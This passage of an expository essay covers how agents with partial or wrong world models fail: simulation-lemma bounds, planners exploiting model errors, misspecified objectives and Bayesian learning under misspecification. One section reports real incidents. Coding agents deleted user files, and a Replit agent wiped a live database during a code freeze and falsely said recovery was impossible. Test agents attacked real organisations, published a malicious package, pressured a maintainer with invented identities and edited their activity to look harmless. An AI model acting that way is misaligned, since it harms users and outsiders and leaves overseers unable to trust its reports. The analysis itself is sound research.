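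A learner may have a revealed incentive to change its data but not do so, perhaps because it lacks the capacity or training, or just hasn't discovered the behaviour. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* therefore uses "unit tests", environments so simple that a learner will pursue any incentive revealed to it.

The retraining algorithm does not represent its effect on borrowers. The procedure that compares branches exploits the effect, but it does not represent borrowers in a way that could count as knowledge. The bank's staff may know that high interest rates cause defaults. The predictions would be the same whether the staff had never thought of this or had decided not to care, so only evidence about the staff could show which was true.

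### Acting on the wrong thing

An agent can have good general rules and still be wrong about what its outputs are connected to. Coding agents and other AI systems that operate computers have made several such mistakes since 2025. Their commands, and sometimes their written reasoning, make it easier to see what went wrong.

In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Gemini CLI, a coding agent from Google, to move the contents of a folder into a new subfolder. WinBuzzer's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025) summarises Gupta's analysis. The command to create the subfolder failed, but the agent continued as if it had worked. On Windows, a command that moves a file into a missing folder renames the file instead. The agent therefore gave every file the same name, and each one overwrote the one before. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*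 records that the operation overwrote all but one of the files. ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident* calls Gupta's GitHub post "now-deleted", so this account depends largely on others' reports of it.

This is the qualification problem followed by a ramification. An attempt to create a folder usually succeeds, but this one failed. Moving the files then had an effect that the agent hadn't allowed for. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the agent foresaw the loss, so it probably acted in ignorance, which it could have avoided by checking that the folder existed. It later told Gupta that it had shown "gross incompetence", but an apology written after the loss is poor evidence of what the agent had predicted.

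A user of the coding tool Cursor reports almost the same accident in *Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)*. The agent wrote a renaming command for the command-line program bash, but a different one, zsh, ran it. The part of each new name that should have varied came out blank, so the images overwrote one another and only one of about 883 remained. The agent left about 250 other files in the folder alone, as the user had asked. Nobody seems to have verified the report independently. If it is accurate, the agent followed the user's instructions but did not know which program would run its command.

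Asking the user first might not have prevented either accident. Fortune (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can require it to ask permission before certain actions, though some give it more freedom to save time. But a request to move some files looks harmless, and Gupta would have had no reason to refuse it without knowing that the folder was missing.

Another accident that month is harder to classify. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database, then apologized* (Nolan, 2025) reports that an agent made by Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change the system. The agent may have known about the freeze, understood what its command would do, and run it anyway, or it may have misjudged the command's effect. The press reports don't settle this, but they do show that the agent was mistaken about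 recovery. It told the user, Jason Lemkin, that it could not restore the data, but the rollback feature worked when he tried it.

Cases like these can't show how often agents ignore the context of a request. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani and colleagues (2025) tested nine of that year's leading models on 90 computer tasks for *blind goal-directedness*, the pursuit of a goal regardless of whether it is feasible, safe or reliable. Some tasks required the agent to notice something in the context, others were ambiguous, and the rest had contradictory or impossible goals. On average, the models showed the behaviour about 81 per cent of the time. Since the tasks were designed to provoke it, the rate in ordinary use could be much lower, and newer models may behave differently.

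The reasons for the failures are more informative than the rate. In what Shayegani and colleagues call *execution-first bias*, an agent focuses on how to do the task without considering whether it should. This looks like ignorance that a moment's thought might have corrected. In a *thought–action disconnect*, the agent acts against its own reasoning. In *request-primacy*, it treats the user's request as reason enough to act. The last two are closer to disregard. Prompts that told agents to reflect or to consider the context helped only a little. Smaller models appeared safer, but only because they were less able to carry out the harmful tasks.

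In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models mistook real computer systems for parts of a test (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). This was the opposite of the 1979 NORAD error, in which a display presented simulated data as a real attack. Each model had to find a secret hidden on another machine in a fictional network. The prompt said there was no internet access, but there was, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had got into the systems of real organisations, three organisations in all.

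Four of the six runs involved Claude Opus 4.7. The fictional company in its task shared a name with a real website, and the model attacked the real company. It obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the model eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. The record shows that it didn't know this earlier. Afterwards, it knew the company was real but may have thought that attacking it was allowed. Anthropic gives that explanation for two runs in one passage and for all such runs in another, so the disclosure doesn't quite settle whether it applies to the other two.

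Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that Mythos 5 had no information about, and the model then entered more of that company's infrastructure. Early in the run, Mythos 5 had written in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It later concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the year on the systems was 2026, and never revised that conclusion.

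This belief was false and weakly supported. Even a well-supported belief might not have justified publishing the package. Suppose success in the test has a value of 1 and a real attack has a value of −1,000. An agent that cares about both should publish the package only if it is more than 99.9 per cent sure that the registry is simulated. Mythos 5 may have been that sure, or it may have given little weight to the possible harm. Its conclusion that everything was simulated is consistent with either.

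The third model, an internal research model, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after working out that the system had no connection to the exercise. This is the clearest case of ignorance, because the model's behaviour changed once it knew. Anthropic says the pattern is consistent with newer models responding better, but that three isolated incidents can't establish this. It also considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. Because Anthropic made the models and ran the tests, that view needs independent review, which the company was discussing with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

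The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found something similar in its own tests that month. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI gave seven models cybersecurity challenges in 122 runs and deliberately allowed them internet access. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

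In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such conduct "genie behavior", a term that suggests an agent that fulfils a request without caring about the rest of the world. But this agent may also have been confused about where the test ended. According to a diagram in AISI's technical report, described by Willison (2026), the agent appeared to believe, mistakenly, that the project was connected to its task.

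AISI calls the evidence mixed and can't say when the agent understood it was acting on real people. After someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It must have expected an audience that could object, but a simulated exercise might have included such an audience too. Nobody had told the agent to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt led agents to think no permitted solution existed. AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behaviour, because agents sometimes acted this way even when they had instructions for the intended solution.

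An agent's beliefs can also get worse during a run. Agents that work for a long time periodically replace their notes with a shorter summary, which another AI model may write. NeuralTrust, a security company, reports that AISI's technical account mentions the danger that a summary can turn an agent's suspicion that somebody is a real person into certainty that they belong to the simulation. The summary would then give the agent no reason to check.

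## How planning enlarges a model's errors

To evaluate each plan, an agent uses its model to predict the result of the first action, then the result of the next action from that predicted state, and so on. A small error can therefore grow over the length of a plan. Errors also influence which plan the agent chooses, because it is more likely to choose a plan whose value the model overestimates.

### The simulation lemma

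In 2002, Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh proved a limit on how far such errors can grow. Their simulation lemma compares a policy's value in the real environment with its value in a model. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives a short proof of the lemma's modern form.

Suppose the environment and the model have the same states, actions and rewards, and differ only in their transition probabilities. Every reward is between 0 and 1. Let ε be the largest L1 distance (twice the total variation distance), over all states and actions, between the true and predicted probabilities of the next state. If ε is 0.01, the model puts at most half a per cent of the probability on the wrong next states for any state and action.

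Now take any fixed policy. Let V(s) be its true value from state s and V̂(s) its value in the model. Each is the next reward plus the discounted average value of the next state:

V(s) = r + γ Σ P(s')V(s')

V̂(s) = r + γ Σ P̂(s')V̂(s')

Subtracting the second line from the first removes r, and the rest splits into two parts:

V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σ [P(s') − P̂(s')] V(s') + γ Σ P̂(s') [V(s') − V̂(s')]

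The first part comes from mispredicting the next state. Every value lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ), the value of earning 1 at every step forever. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so subtracting the same number from every V(s') doesn't change this part. Subtracting the midpoint, 1/(2(1−γ)), leaves each value within 1/(2(1−γ)) of zero, so the first part is at most γε/(2(1−γ)).

The second part comes from errors about everything after the next state. If D is the largest error from any state, this part is at most γD. Therefore

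D ≤ γε/(2(1−γ)) + γD, which gives D ≤ γε/(2(1−γ)²).

With ε at 0.01 and γ at 0.9, the error is at most 0.45, and the highest possible value is 10. Raising γ to 0.99 makes the agent look ten times as far ahead. The highest possible value also rises tenfold, to 100, but the bound on the error rises 110-fold, to 49.5.

Lobel and Parr show that this limit is too pessimistic for far-sighted agents, because it counts half a per cent of the total probability as going astray at every step, including the part that has already gone astray. Their exact limit is 0.43 at γ = 0.9 and 33.1 at γ = 0.99. A model can reach it with an ordinary mistake. Suppose a pump earns 1 at every step, and the model predicts that it will run forever, but the pump has a 0.5 per cent chance at each step of breaking down for good. At γ = 0.99, the model values the pump at 100, but its true value is 66.9.

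An agent that chooses the best policy according to its model can lose up to twice the limit on the error in its value estimates, since it may overrate the policy it picks and underrate the best one.

The lemma is less reassuring for a partial model, because its ε has to cover every state and action, including those the agent has never tried, and every value of the omitted variables u. The drug machine predicts a success rate of 93 per cent for patients whose true rate is 40 per cent, so its ε is at least 1.06. At γ = 0.9 the original limit is then about 48, which rules nothing out because the maximum possible is 10. The lemma also covers only rewards that depend on the modelled variables x. Even if the delivery robot's ε were zero, the lemma would set no limit on what happens to the rug.

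### Searching for errors

The lemma applies to a policy fixed in advance. A planner compares many plans and picks the one with the best predicted outcome, so it tends to pick plans whose outcomes the model overestimates.

Suppose a courier robot knows one route that is worth exactly 5.5. Every untried route is worth 5, but the model's estimate for each is either 1 too high or 1 too low, with equal probability. If the robot considers one untried route, it picks that route half the time and earns 5.25 on average. If it considers ten, at least one has an estimate of 6 in all but one case in 1,024, so the robot earns 5 almost every time while expecting 6. The model's estimates are still right on average, and considering more routes doesn't make any of them less accurate.

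Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, prove a general version. Let σ be the spread (the standard deviation) of the errors across N candidate plans. Let wᵢ be the weight the planner gives to plan i, scaled so that each plan gets 1 if the planner has no preference. The planner's predicted gain from choosing can exceed its true gain by at most

σ √[(1/N) Σ (wᵢ − 1)²].

For a planner that always picks the best-looking of N plans, the root is √(N − 1), or about 16 for 256 plans. An error that affects all plans equally does no harm because it doesn't change which plan the planner picks.

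Their experiments mainly tested errors in a learned reward. The planner searched in an exact simulator but scored its plans with a neural network trained on people's comparisons of short clips. On a simulated running robot, the true return fell from 480 with gentle search to 262 with hard search. When the planner used the true reward instead, the same change raised the return from 884 to 980. For a task in which a robot arm had to open a drawer, one of the two researchers supplied 300 comparisons. The arm opened the drawer in all 20 runs with the gentlest search, but left it shut in all 20 with much harder searches. Bakshi and Bose report that the effect persisted with a learned model of the dynamics.

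Ordinary accuracy tests can miss this. In Bakshi and Bose's experiments, the learned rewards still agreed with 75 to 97 per cent of the comparisons set aside for testing. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) explains that a dynamics model's average error on its training data doesn't limit its error on the plans a planner considers, because those plans can lead to states quite different from those in the data.

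Reinforcement-learning researchers call this problem model exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if some policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the environment. It proves that if an agent can vary its action probabilities freely, every model is exploitable unless it puts all policies in the same order as their values in the environment or gives them all the same value. This remains true if the agent considers only policies that are close to the best. But the theorem shows only that a wrongly ranked pair exists. The two policies may differ very little in value, and a planner may never choose between them.

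### Training inside a model

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) contains the best-known demonstration of model exploitation, in the video game Doom. The player must dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from across a room, and scores one point for every time step survived, up to 2,100. The task counts as solved if the player averages above 750 points over 100 games.

Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play. One neural network learned to compress each frame to 64 numbers, and another learned to predict the next frame's numbers and whether the player would die. A controller with only 1,088 parameters then trained entirely on these predictions. In early attempts, the controller found a way of moving that sometimes stopped the model's monsters from shooting or made fireballs vanish as they formed, neither of which can happen in the real game.

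The network predicts a range of possible outcomes, and a temperature setting controls how randomly the program picks among them. Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in the game.

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

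Random play scores about 210 in the game, so the two controllers with nearly perfect scores in the model had learned nothing useful. At the lowest temperature, a high score in the model took no skill, because the monsters never fired whatever the controller did. More randomness made the model's flaws harder to exploit. At a temperature of 1.15, the model was harder than the game, and the controller scored higher in the game than in training. At 1.30, the model was too hard to learn much from. Scores varied widely between games (the 1,092 has a standard deviation of 556), so the exact order of the best settings is uncertain. The broad pattern is clear, but only because Ha and Schmidhuber could test their controllers in the real game; if they had relied on scores in the model alone, they would have chosen the worst setting.

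Newer world-models generate realistic video of robots at work, and researchers use them to test and train the policies that control the robots. For a fixed policy, the predictions can be good. In *WoVR+* (2026), two policies attempted each of three tasks 120 times on a real robot and 120 times in a learned model. Across the six pairs of task and policy, the real and simulated success rates had a correlation of 0.97. But this comparison came before any training against the model, so the policies had not yet been optimized in a way that could exploit its errors.

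*DreamTrue* (2026) found that other models made failed grasps look successful. On a straight line fitted to their predictions, a policy that always fails has a predicted success rate of 8.7 per cent, while one that succeeds 90 per cent of the time has a predicted rate of 91.4 per cent. This is bad for a planner because the worst policies are overrated the most.

Training changes the policy, which then reaches states that the model learned little about. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) says that a fixed simulator fails most often on these states. One remedy it describes is to feed the new policy's attempts back into the model. *WoVR* (2026) warns that long imagined sequences can end in false signals of success, and training then optimizes the policy for those signals.

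A flawed model can still be useful for training. *HaWMPO* (2026) compares several methods on simulated robot tasks, each with a world-model that stays fixed after its own training. A standard policy with no training in a model succeeded 48.7 per cent of the time. An earlier method, WMPO, raised this to 56.8 per cent, and HaWMPO, which takes account of the model's hallucinations, raised it to 63.7 per cent. If hallucinations explain the difference between the two methods, they nearly halved WMPO's gain, but training in the model still helped.

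### Objectives that omit what people value

Even with a perfect model, planning can do harm if the objective omits something people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world as a list of attributes, and a person wants more of each. A robot's objective counts only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, so once the robot has used everything available, it can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

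One of their examples is a system that recommends content. Suppose its objective includes advertising revenue, r, but not its users' well-being, w. With invented numbers, let the person's true utility be 20r + w and the resource limit be r² + w ≤ 100. Each extra unit of revenue then requires giving up more well-being than the last.

| Revenue r | Well-being w | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
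| 10 | 0 | 200 |
| 20 | −300 | 100 |
| 30 | −800 | −200 |

At first the system makes the person better off. Beyond r = 10 each gain in revenue lowers true utility, but the system has no reason to stop.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this must happen under certain conditions. The main one is that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. If this holds and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, a robot that optimises its objective to the limit will eventually bring the person's utility to or below any given level, however low. This is true whichever attributes the objective omits and whatever method the robot uses.

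The proviso matters a great deal because, if well-being could not fall below 0, the system in the example would stop at r = 10, which is the best possible state. A lower limit offers less protection if reaching it is itself a disaster, such as a patient's death. The resource assumption matters too, because the system would have no reason to reduce well-being if that did not free resources for revenue. The delivery robot, by contrast, gains nothing from the mud itself.

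The theorem also concerns optimisation to the limit. In the example, the person still gains if the system stops before r = 20. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) uses different assumptions and also reaches a mixed conclusion. It finds that any misspecification, however small, permits some catastrophic objective, but the objective in its proof is unnatural, and natural objectives need not be catastrophic.

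### Planning less far ahead

Since errors grow with the length of a plan, an agent with a poor model might do better with shorter plans. Nan Jiang and colleagues showed in 2015 that an agent should use a shorter horizon when it has little data. Alver and Precup adapt their result to partial models. For a fixed number of candidate policies, their upper limit on the loss from planning is proportional to 1/(1−γ)² and to 1/√n, where γ is the discount factor used in planning and n is the number of times the agent has tried each action in each state. Quadrupling the data halves the limit, and shortening the horizon by lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 divides it by 100. The limit also rises slowly with the number of policies the planner searches.

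*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives a "safe horizon" from Lobel and Parr's version of the simulation lemma. Suppose that a designer can accept a wrong ranking unless the model and the environment each prefer their own choice by more than 1 point. The safe horizon is then

1 + 1/√δ steps,

where δ is half of ε. For the model with an ε of 0.01, this is about 15 steps. To double it, the designer would have to cut the model's error to roughly a quarter.

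Experiments modestly support keeping plans short. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared several planners' predicted returns with the returns they received. The predictions were too high by 2.05 to 2.19 for 10-step plans and by 2.41 to 2.56 for 30-step plans. Much of this overestimate probably came from the estimate of value at the end of each plan, which the training method tends to inflate.

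A short horizon can also make an agent neglect delayed harm, even if its model is perfect. Suppose the drug machine can give a strong dose that earns it 1 point an hour for ten hours, then destroys the patient's kidneys and earns it nothing more. A weaker dose earns an average of 0.8 points an hour indefinitely. With γ at 0.99, the weaker dose is worth 80 points and the strong one about 9.6. With γ at 0.8, the weaker dose is worth 4 points and the strong one about 4.5, so the machine gives the strong dose.

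Bakshi and Bose observed something like this on a simulated hopping robot. Their planner had the true reward and an exact simulator but looked only 20 steps ahead. Searching harder lowered its return from 575 to 396, because its plans usually led the robot to fall over later in the run, after the steps they covered.

### Planning again after every observation

An agent can plan many steps ahead but take only the first, observe the result, and plan again. Engineers call this model predictive control. Each plan starts from what the agent just observed, so errors about x don't accumulate from one action to the next.

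*Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small differences between predicted and actual returns when a planner of this kind was tested on swinging a jointed pendulum upright. It suggests that this was probably because the planner used a short horizon and replanned constantly. The test covered one task, with 30 episodes, and a planner that swings a pendulum the wrong way can try again.

Replanning corrects the agent's position but not its model. Bakshi and Bose's planner made a new plan at every step, and the drawer still stayed shut. If a reward or prediction is wrong in the same way each time, the agent can keep making the same bad choice. Replanning also can't correct for what the agent doesn't observe, so even if the drug machine made a new plan every minute, it would still have no information about a patient's kidneys.

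The worst case is an error that the agent can't undo. Even if the owner of the pump from earlier makes a new plan after every step, the model still predicts that the pump will never break. The chance that it breaks within 100 steps is still 39 per cent, and the owner discovers the error only after the pump has broken. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) tested a planner that chose a new action at every step but had noisy information about which of two goals was active. It succeeded in 197 of 240 episodes, ran out of time in 8, and walked into a hazard in 35. The model's total prediction error didn't indicate which episodes would fail.

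People can also correct the objective as they go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a person who keeps updating the robot's objective to include the attributes that currently matter most can guarantee an improvement, up to a point. The robot must waste no resources and change the world slowly relative to how often the person updates the objective. Without such limits, it could do unbounded harm before the first update, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off at once.

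### Using the world as the model

Around 1990, the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that robots do without a stored model of the world. He argued that the world is its own best model because it is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot should sense it often and respond directly. Brooks built robots from layers of simple behaviours. One layer might steer the robot away from nearby objects, while another might make it wander when nothing was in its way.

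A robot without stored predictions avoids several of the problems above. It has no prediction errors that could make a bad plan look good, and no outdated map that could lead it into a chair that has moved. Testing a policy in the real game, as Ha and Schmidhuber did, and feeding its new attempts back into the model also rely on the world itself rather than on the model's predictions alone.

However, a robot senses only part of the world. The Thule radar observed the world continuously, but its operators still needed to know about the moon to interpret the echo. A robot without a model will also fail at tasks that require anticipating what it can't yet sense. If it responds only to nearby objects, it may follow a corridor that ends at a locked door.

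Brooks's approach works best where mistakes do little harm or can be undone. A wandering robot can touch a chair and turn around, and a game of Doom can start again. Zhu points out that interactions in real environments may be expensive or impossible to reset. The patient's body is the best available model of how the patient will respond to a new dose, but the drug machine can use that model only by giving the dose.

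## Learning when the true world is not among the hypotheses

Experience can correct a model, but only towards something the agent can represent. A learning agent starts with a *hypothesis class*, the set of environments to which it gives some probability. Proofs that such an agent will learn to act well usually assume *realizability*, meaning that the true environment is in this set. With a partial model, this assumption usually fails. Suppose the drug machine considers every success rate from 0 to 100 per cent but assumes that the rate is the same throughout the hospital. If the rate is 93 per cent on one ward and 64 per cent on another, all of its hypotheses are false, however much data it collects.

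### What Bayes' rule still guarantees

Bayes' rule raises the probability of hypotheses that predicted well and lowers the probability of the others. Let π(h) be the agent's initial probability for a hypothesis h, and let h(e) be the probability that h gives to a whole sequence of observations e. The agent's own probability for e is a weighted average over all its hypotheses, so it is at least π(h) · h(e). Taking logarithms gives

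agent's total log loss ≤ h's total log loss + log(1/π(h)).

*Log loss* is the negative logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what then happened. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If an event happens, the loss is 0.69 nats for a forecast of 50 per cent and 4.6 nats for a forecast of 1 per cent.

If the agent gives h a prior probability π(h) of 1/1000, its total log loss can never exceed h's by more than about 6.9 nats, however many predictions it makes. Over 10,000 predictions, that averages less than a thousandth of a nat per prediction. The proof doesn't require h to be true. Demski and Garrabrant compare the hypotheses to experts. The agent trusts an expert more when that expert's predictions turn out better than its own.

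We can infer little from this guarantee about how well the agent will act. A lorry driver might give a probability of 1/1000 to the hypothesis that a bridge is certain to collapse under the lorry. If the bridge does collapse, the driver's forecast has a log loss of 6.9 nats, which is within the limit, but the collapse may kill the driver.

Log loss also gives no extra weight to the predictions that matter for a decision. Suppose the drug machine predicts 20 routine readings for each patient, such as pulse and temperature, as well as whether the dose will be safe. Hypothesis A gives a probability of 0.9 to each routine reading that then occurs, and hypothesis B gives 0.8. On the safety of the dose, A gives only 0.2 to what happens, and B gives 0.9. Compared with B, A gains 2.4 nats per patient on the routine readings and loses 1.5 on the dose. If the machine starts with equal probabilities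 for the two, after ten patients it favours A by about 5,000 to 1, although A is wrong about the dose's safety, the only prediction that matters for the machine's decision.

The guarantee also covers only observations the agent makes, so it doesn't limit errors about actions the agent never tries. Demski and Garrabrant say that even for AIXI, the known results about actions all assume that one of the agent's hypotheses is true, although the limit on prediction errors does not. They add that without this assumption, called realizability, an agent's probabilities may be badly calibrated, its estimates of averages and hidden variables may be wrong, and it may misidentify what causes what. Its beliefs may also never settle.

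### A fair coin and two wrong hypotheses

An agent watches someone toss a fair coin but considers only two possibilities, that the coin lands heads a quarter of the time or three quarters of the time. It starts with equal probabilities for both. Each head is three times as likely under the second hypothesis as under the first, and each tail is three times less likely, so the odds in favour of 3/4 are

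3^(heads − tails).

The difference between heads and tails keeps returning to zero, but it wanders further and further away in between. After 100 tosses, a difference of 10 is typical, which gives odds of 59,049 to 1 in favour of one hypothesis. The chance that the agent is more than 99 per cent sure of one hypothesis is 62 per cent after 100 tosses and 96 per cent after 10,000. Sooner or later, the agent will become just as sure of the other one.

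While it believes in 3/4, the agent will pay up to 75p for a ticket that pays £1 on heads, though the ticket is worth only 50p. Before the first toss it would have valued the ticket correctly, because the average of 1/4 and 3/4 is 1/2, so in this case learning has made its decisions worse. The log loss guarantee still holds, so the agent never falls more than 0.69 nats behind the better hypothesis, but both hypotheses predict badly.

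### The closest wrong hypothesis

The beliefs about the coin never settle because the two hypotheses are equally far from the truth. Statisticians measure this distance with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*,

D = Σ p(y) log[p(y)/q(y)],

which is the average extra log loss per observation from predicting with q when the truth is p. For the fair coin, D is 0.144 nats for both hypotheses. If the coin landed heads 60 per cent of the time, D would be 0.054 for the hypothesis of 3/4 and 0.274 for the hypothesis of 1/4. The difference accumulates with every toss, and after 100 tosses the odds would typically be about 3.5 billion to 1 in favour of 3/4.

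Robert Berk proved a general result of this kind in 1966. He and later researchers showed that, under certain conditions, Bayesian inference learns the hypothesis with the smallest KL divergence from the truth (Jewson, 2026, *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*). When several hypotheses tie for the smallest divergence, the probability concentrates on that group but may keep shifting among its members.

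Learning can be slow when none of the agent's hypotheses is true. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, discuss an agent that considers only two possible biases for a coin, 0.2 and 0.8. If the true bias is 0.6, there is roughly a one in ten chance that the evidence from 50 tosses won't favour 0.8, the better hypothesis. If the true bias were 0.8, the chance would be less than one in ten thousand.

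The closest hypothesis may also be of little use. If the drug machine divides its time equally between its two wards, its estimate of the success rate will settle at 78.5 per cent, which is wrong for both. After 10,000 patients, its 95 per cent credible interval will extend only about 0.8 percentage points either side of that figure. Jewson points out that a false model's intervals can also misstate the uncertainty about the closest hypothesis. For instance, if the machine took ten identical readings from each patient and counted them as ten patients, its interval would be less than a third of the correct width. More data generally doesn't solve either problem.

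### Regression with points that look easy

Grünwald and van Ommen found that standard Bayesian regression, which fits a curve or formula to data, can go badly wrong on a simple problem. In one version, a coin toss determines each data point. On heads, x is a random number between −1 and 1, and y is zero plus random noise. On tails, both x and y are exactly zero. The hypotheses are polynomial curves, from a flat line up to degree 50, each with the same amount of noise everywhere. The flat line at y = 0 is the right curve, but every hypothesis is false because half of the points have no noise. After 100 points, the Bayesian method fitted a curve with spurious bends.

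In Grünwald and van Ommen's main experiment, y depended on four variables, and the model could use up to 50. For the first 100 observations, the method's average squared error was about three times that of the best hypothesis. The method performed excellently when the noise was the same everywhere, as the model assumed. When that assumption was false, the method eventually recovered, but recovery took much longer when the model could use up to 100 variables. Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that with unlimited variables it would never recover. They have no proof of this for regression, though Grünwald and Langford had proved a similar failure for a more artificial problem.

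The log loss stayed low throughout. A Bayesian forecast is a mixture of many hypotheses, and a mixture can fit the data better than any of its parts, just as the even mixture of two wrong coins predicted the fair coin perfectly. In the regression, the candidate curves can agree at the easy points and spread out elsewhere, so their mixture has little uncertainty at the easy points and more elsewhere. No single hypothesis in the model has uncertainty that varies in this way. The mixture therefore has a good log loss even though its hypotheses are individually poor, and when the method averages their curves to predict y, its squared error is large.

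Grünwald and van Ommen's repair makes the agent learn more slowly. It raises the probability that each hypothesis gives to the data to a power η, the *learning rate*:

new probability of h ∝ π(h) · h(e)^η

Setting η to 1 gives Bayes' rule, and setting it to 0 means the agent never learns. SafeBayes goes through the data in order with each of several values of η. At each point, it calculates the expected log loss of predicting with a single hypothesis drawn at random from the agent's current beliefs. It then chooses the η with the lowest total loss. Because this score tests hypotheses one at a time, a mixture can't earn a better score by predicting better than the individual hypotheses in it. The usual Bayesian methods for choosing η failed because they score the mixture.

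SafeBayes did far better than the standard method when the model was wrong, and usually only slightly worse when the model was right. Grünwald and van Ommen call the data "evilly chosen" and say that further study is needed to find out whether similar failures occur with real data.

However, a lower learning rate doesn't add the missing hypothesis. With η at 0.1, the typical odds after 100 tosses of the fair coin are 3 to 1 instead of 59,049 to 1, but after 10,000 tosses they reach 59,049 to 1.

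Jewson also reviews methods that replace log loss with a loss chosen for the task. If the drug machine scored its hypotheses only on the safety of the dose, it would favour B over A by more than three million to one after ten patients. The designer has to know which predictions matter and decide how much weight to give the loss, because doubling the loss leaves the best hypothesis unchanged but makes the agent more confident.

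### When the agent's choices select its evidence

In many problems, an agent's beliefs determine its actions, and its actions determine what it observes. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) describes the strategies and beliefs such an agent can settle on. A strategy is a *Berk–Nash equilibrium* if it is the best strategy according to the agent's beliefs, and those beliefs give probability only to the hypotheses closest to the truth on the data that the strategy produces. The paper measures closeness by KL divergence, weighted by how often the agent takes each action. With several agents, each must meet both conditions.

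In one example, a monopolist with no costs can charge a price of 2 or 10. Average sales are 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high price, so average revenue is 68 or 20, and the low price is better. The monopolist believes that average sales are a − b × price, where a is between 33 and 40 and b is between 3 and 3.5. The line that fits both prices is 42 − 4 × price, so the true values of a and b are both outside those ranges.

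| Prices charged so far | A best-fitting belief about sales | Predicted revenue at 2 | Predicted revenue at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 | 40 − 3 × price | 68 | 100 |
| Always 10 | 37 − 3.5 × price | 60 | 20 |
| 2 in 35 periods out of 36 | 40 − 3⅓ × price | 66.7 | 66.7 |

A monopolist who always charges 2 predicts sales at that price perfectly but concludes that 10 would bring in more. One who always charges 10 comes to prefer 2, because several lines fit sales at 10 equally well and all of them favour the low price. In the only equilibrium, the monopolist charges 2 in 35 periods out of 36 on average and 10 in the other, believes that both prices bring in 66.7, and so has no reason to change.

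This belief is wrong about both prices, but it correctly predicts the average revenue of 66.7 (35/36 of 68 plus 1/36 of 20). The error would therefore show up only in separate records for each price, since the monopolist expects to sell 6.7 units at the high price and sells 2. Still, no line within the allowed ranges fits the data better overall.

In the performative predictions discussed earlier, a forecast changed the world, whereas the monopolist's customers behave the same way throughout. The prices only determine which part of their behaviour the monopolist sees most often.

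Another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples shows how this can make a false belief look well supported. A student performs twice, and the two results are independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After the first performance, the instructor praises or criticises the student, which has no effect on the second. Poor performances tend to be followed by better ones and good performances by worse ones, but the instructor doesn't know this and thinks the feedback caused the change. Criticising a good performance or praising a bad one damages the instructor's reputation, in proportion to how good or bad the performance was.

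If that cost is about 1.8 per unit, the instructor ends up criticising the 84 per cent of performances that fall below 1. Criticism then seems to raise the next result by 0.29 and praise to lower it by 1.5. Praise looks so harmful because the instructor now reserves it for exceptional performances, which the student rarely repeats.

Esponda and Pouzo prove that if behaviour settles down, it settles at a Berk–Nash equilibrium. Their proof assumes that agents maximise their immediate payoff and that small random changes in payoffs affect their choices. It doesn't guarantee that behaviour will settle.

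A false model can also lead to the right action. Esponda and Pouzo consider a worker who doesn't realise that the tax rate rises with income. Suppose the tax is the square of income divided by 400. At an income of 100, the worker pays 25, an average rate of 25 per cent, but each extra pound costs 50p in tax. A worker who assumes each extra pound is taxed at the average rate will work too much. One who fits a straight line to the tax paid at nearby incomes will find the 50 per cent rate and choose the right amount of work. The straight line is wrong for the tax schedule as a whole but right about how a small change in effort affects the tax, which is all the decision requires.

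### Logical induction

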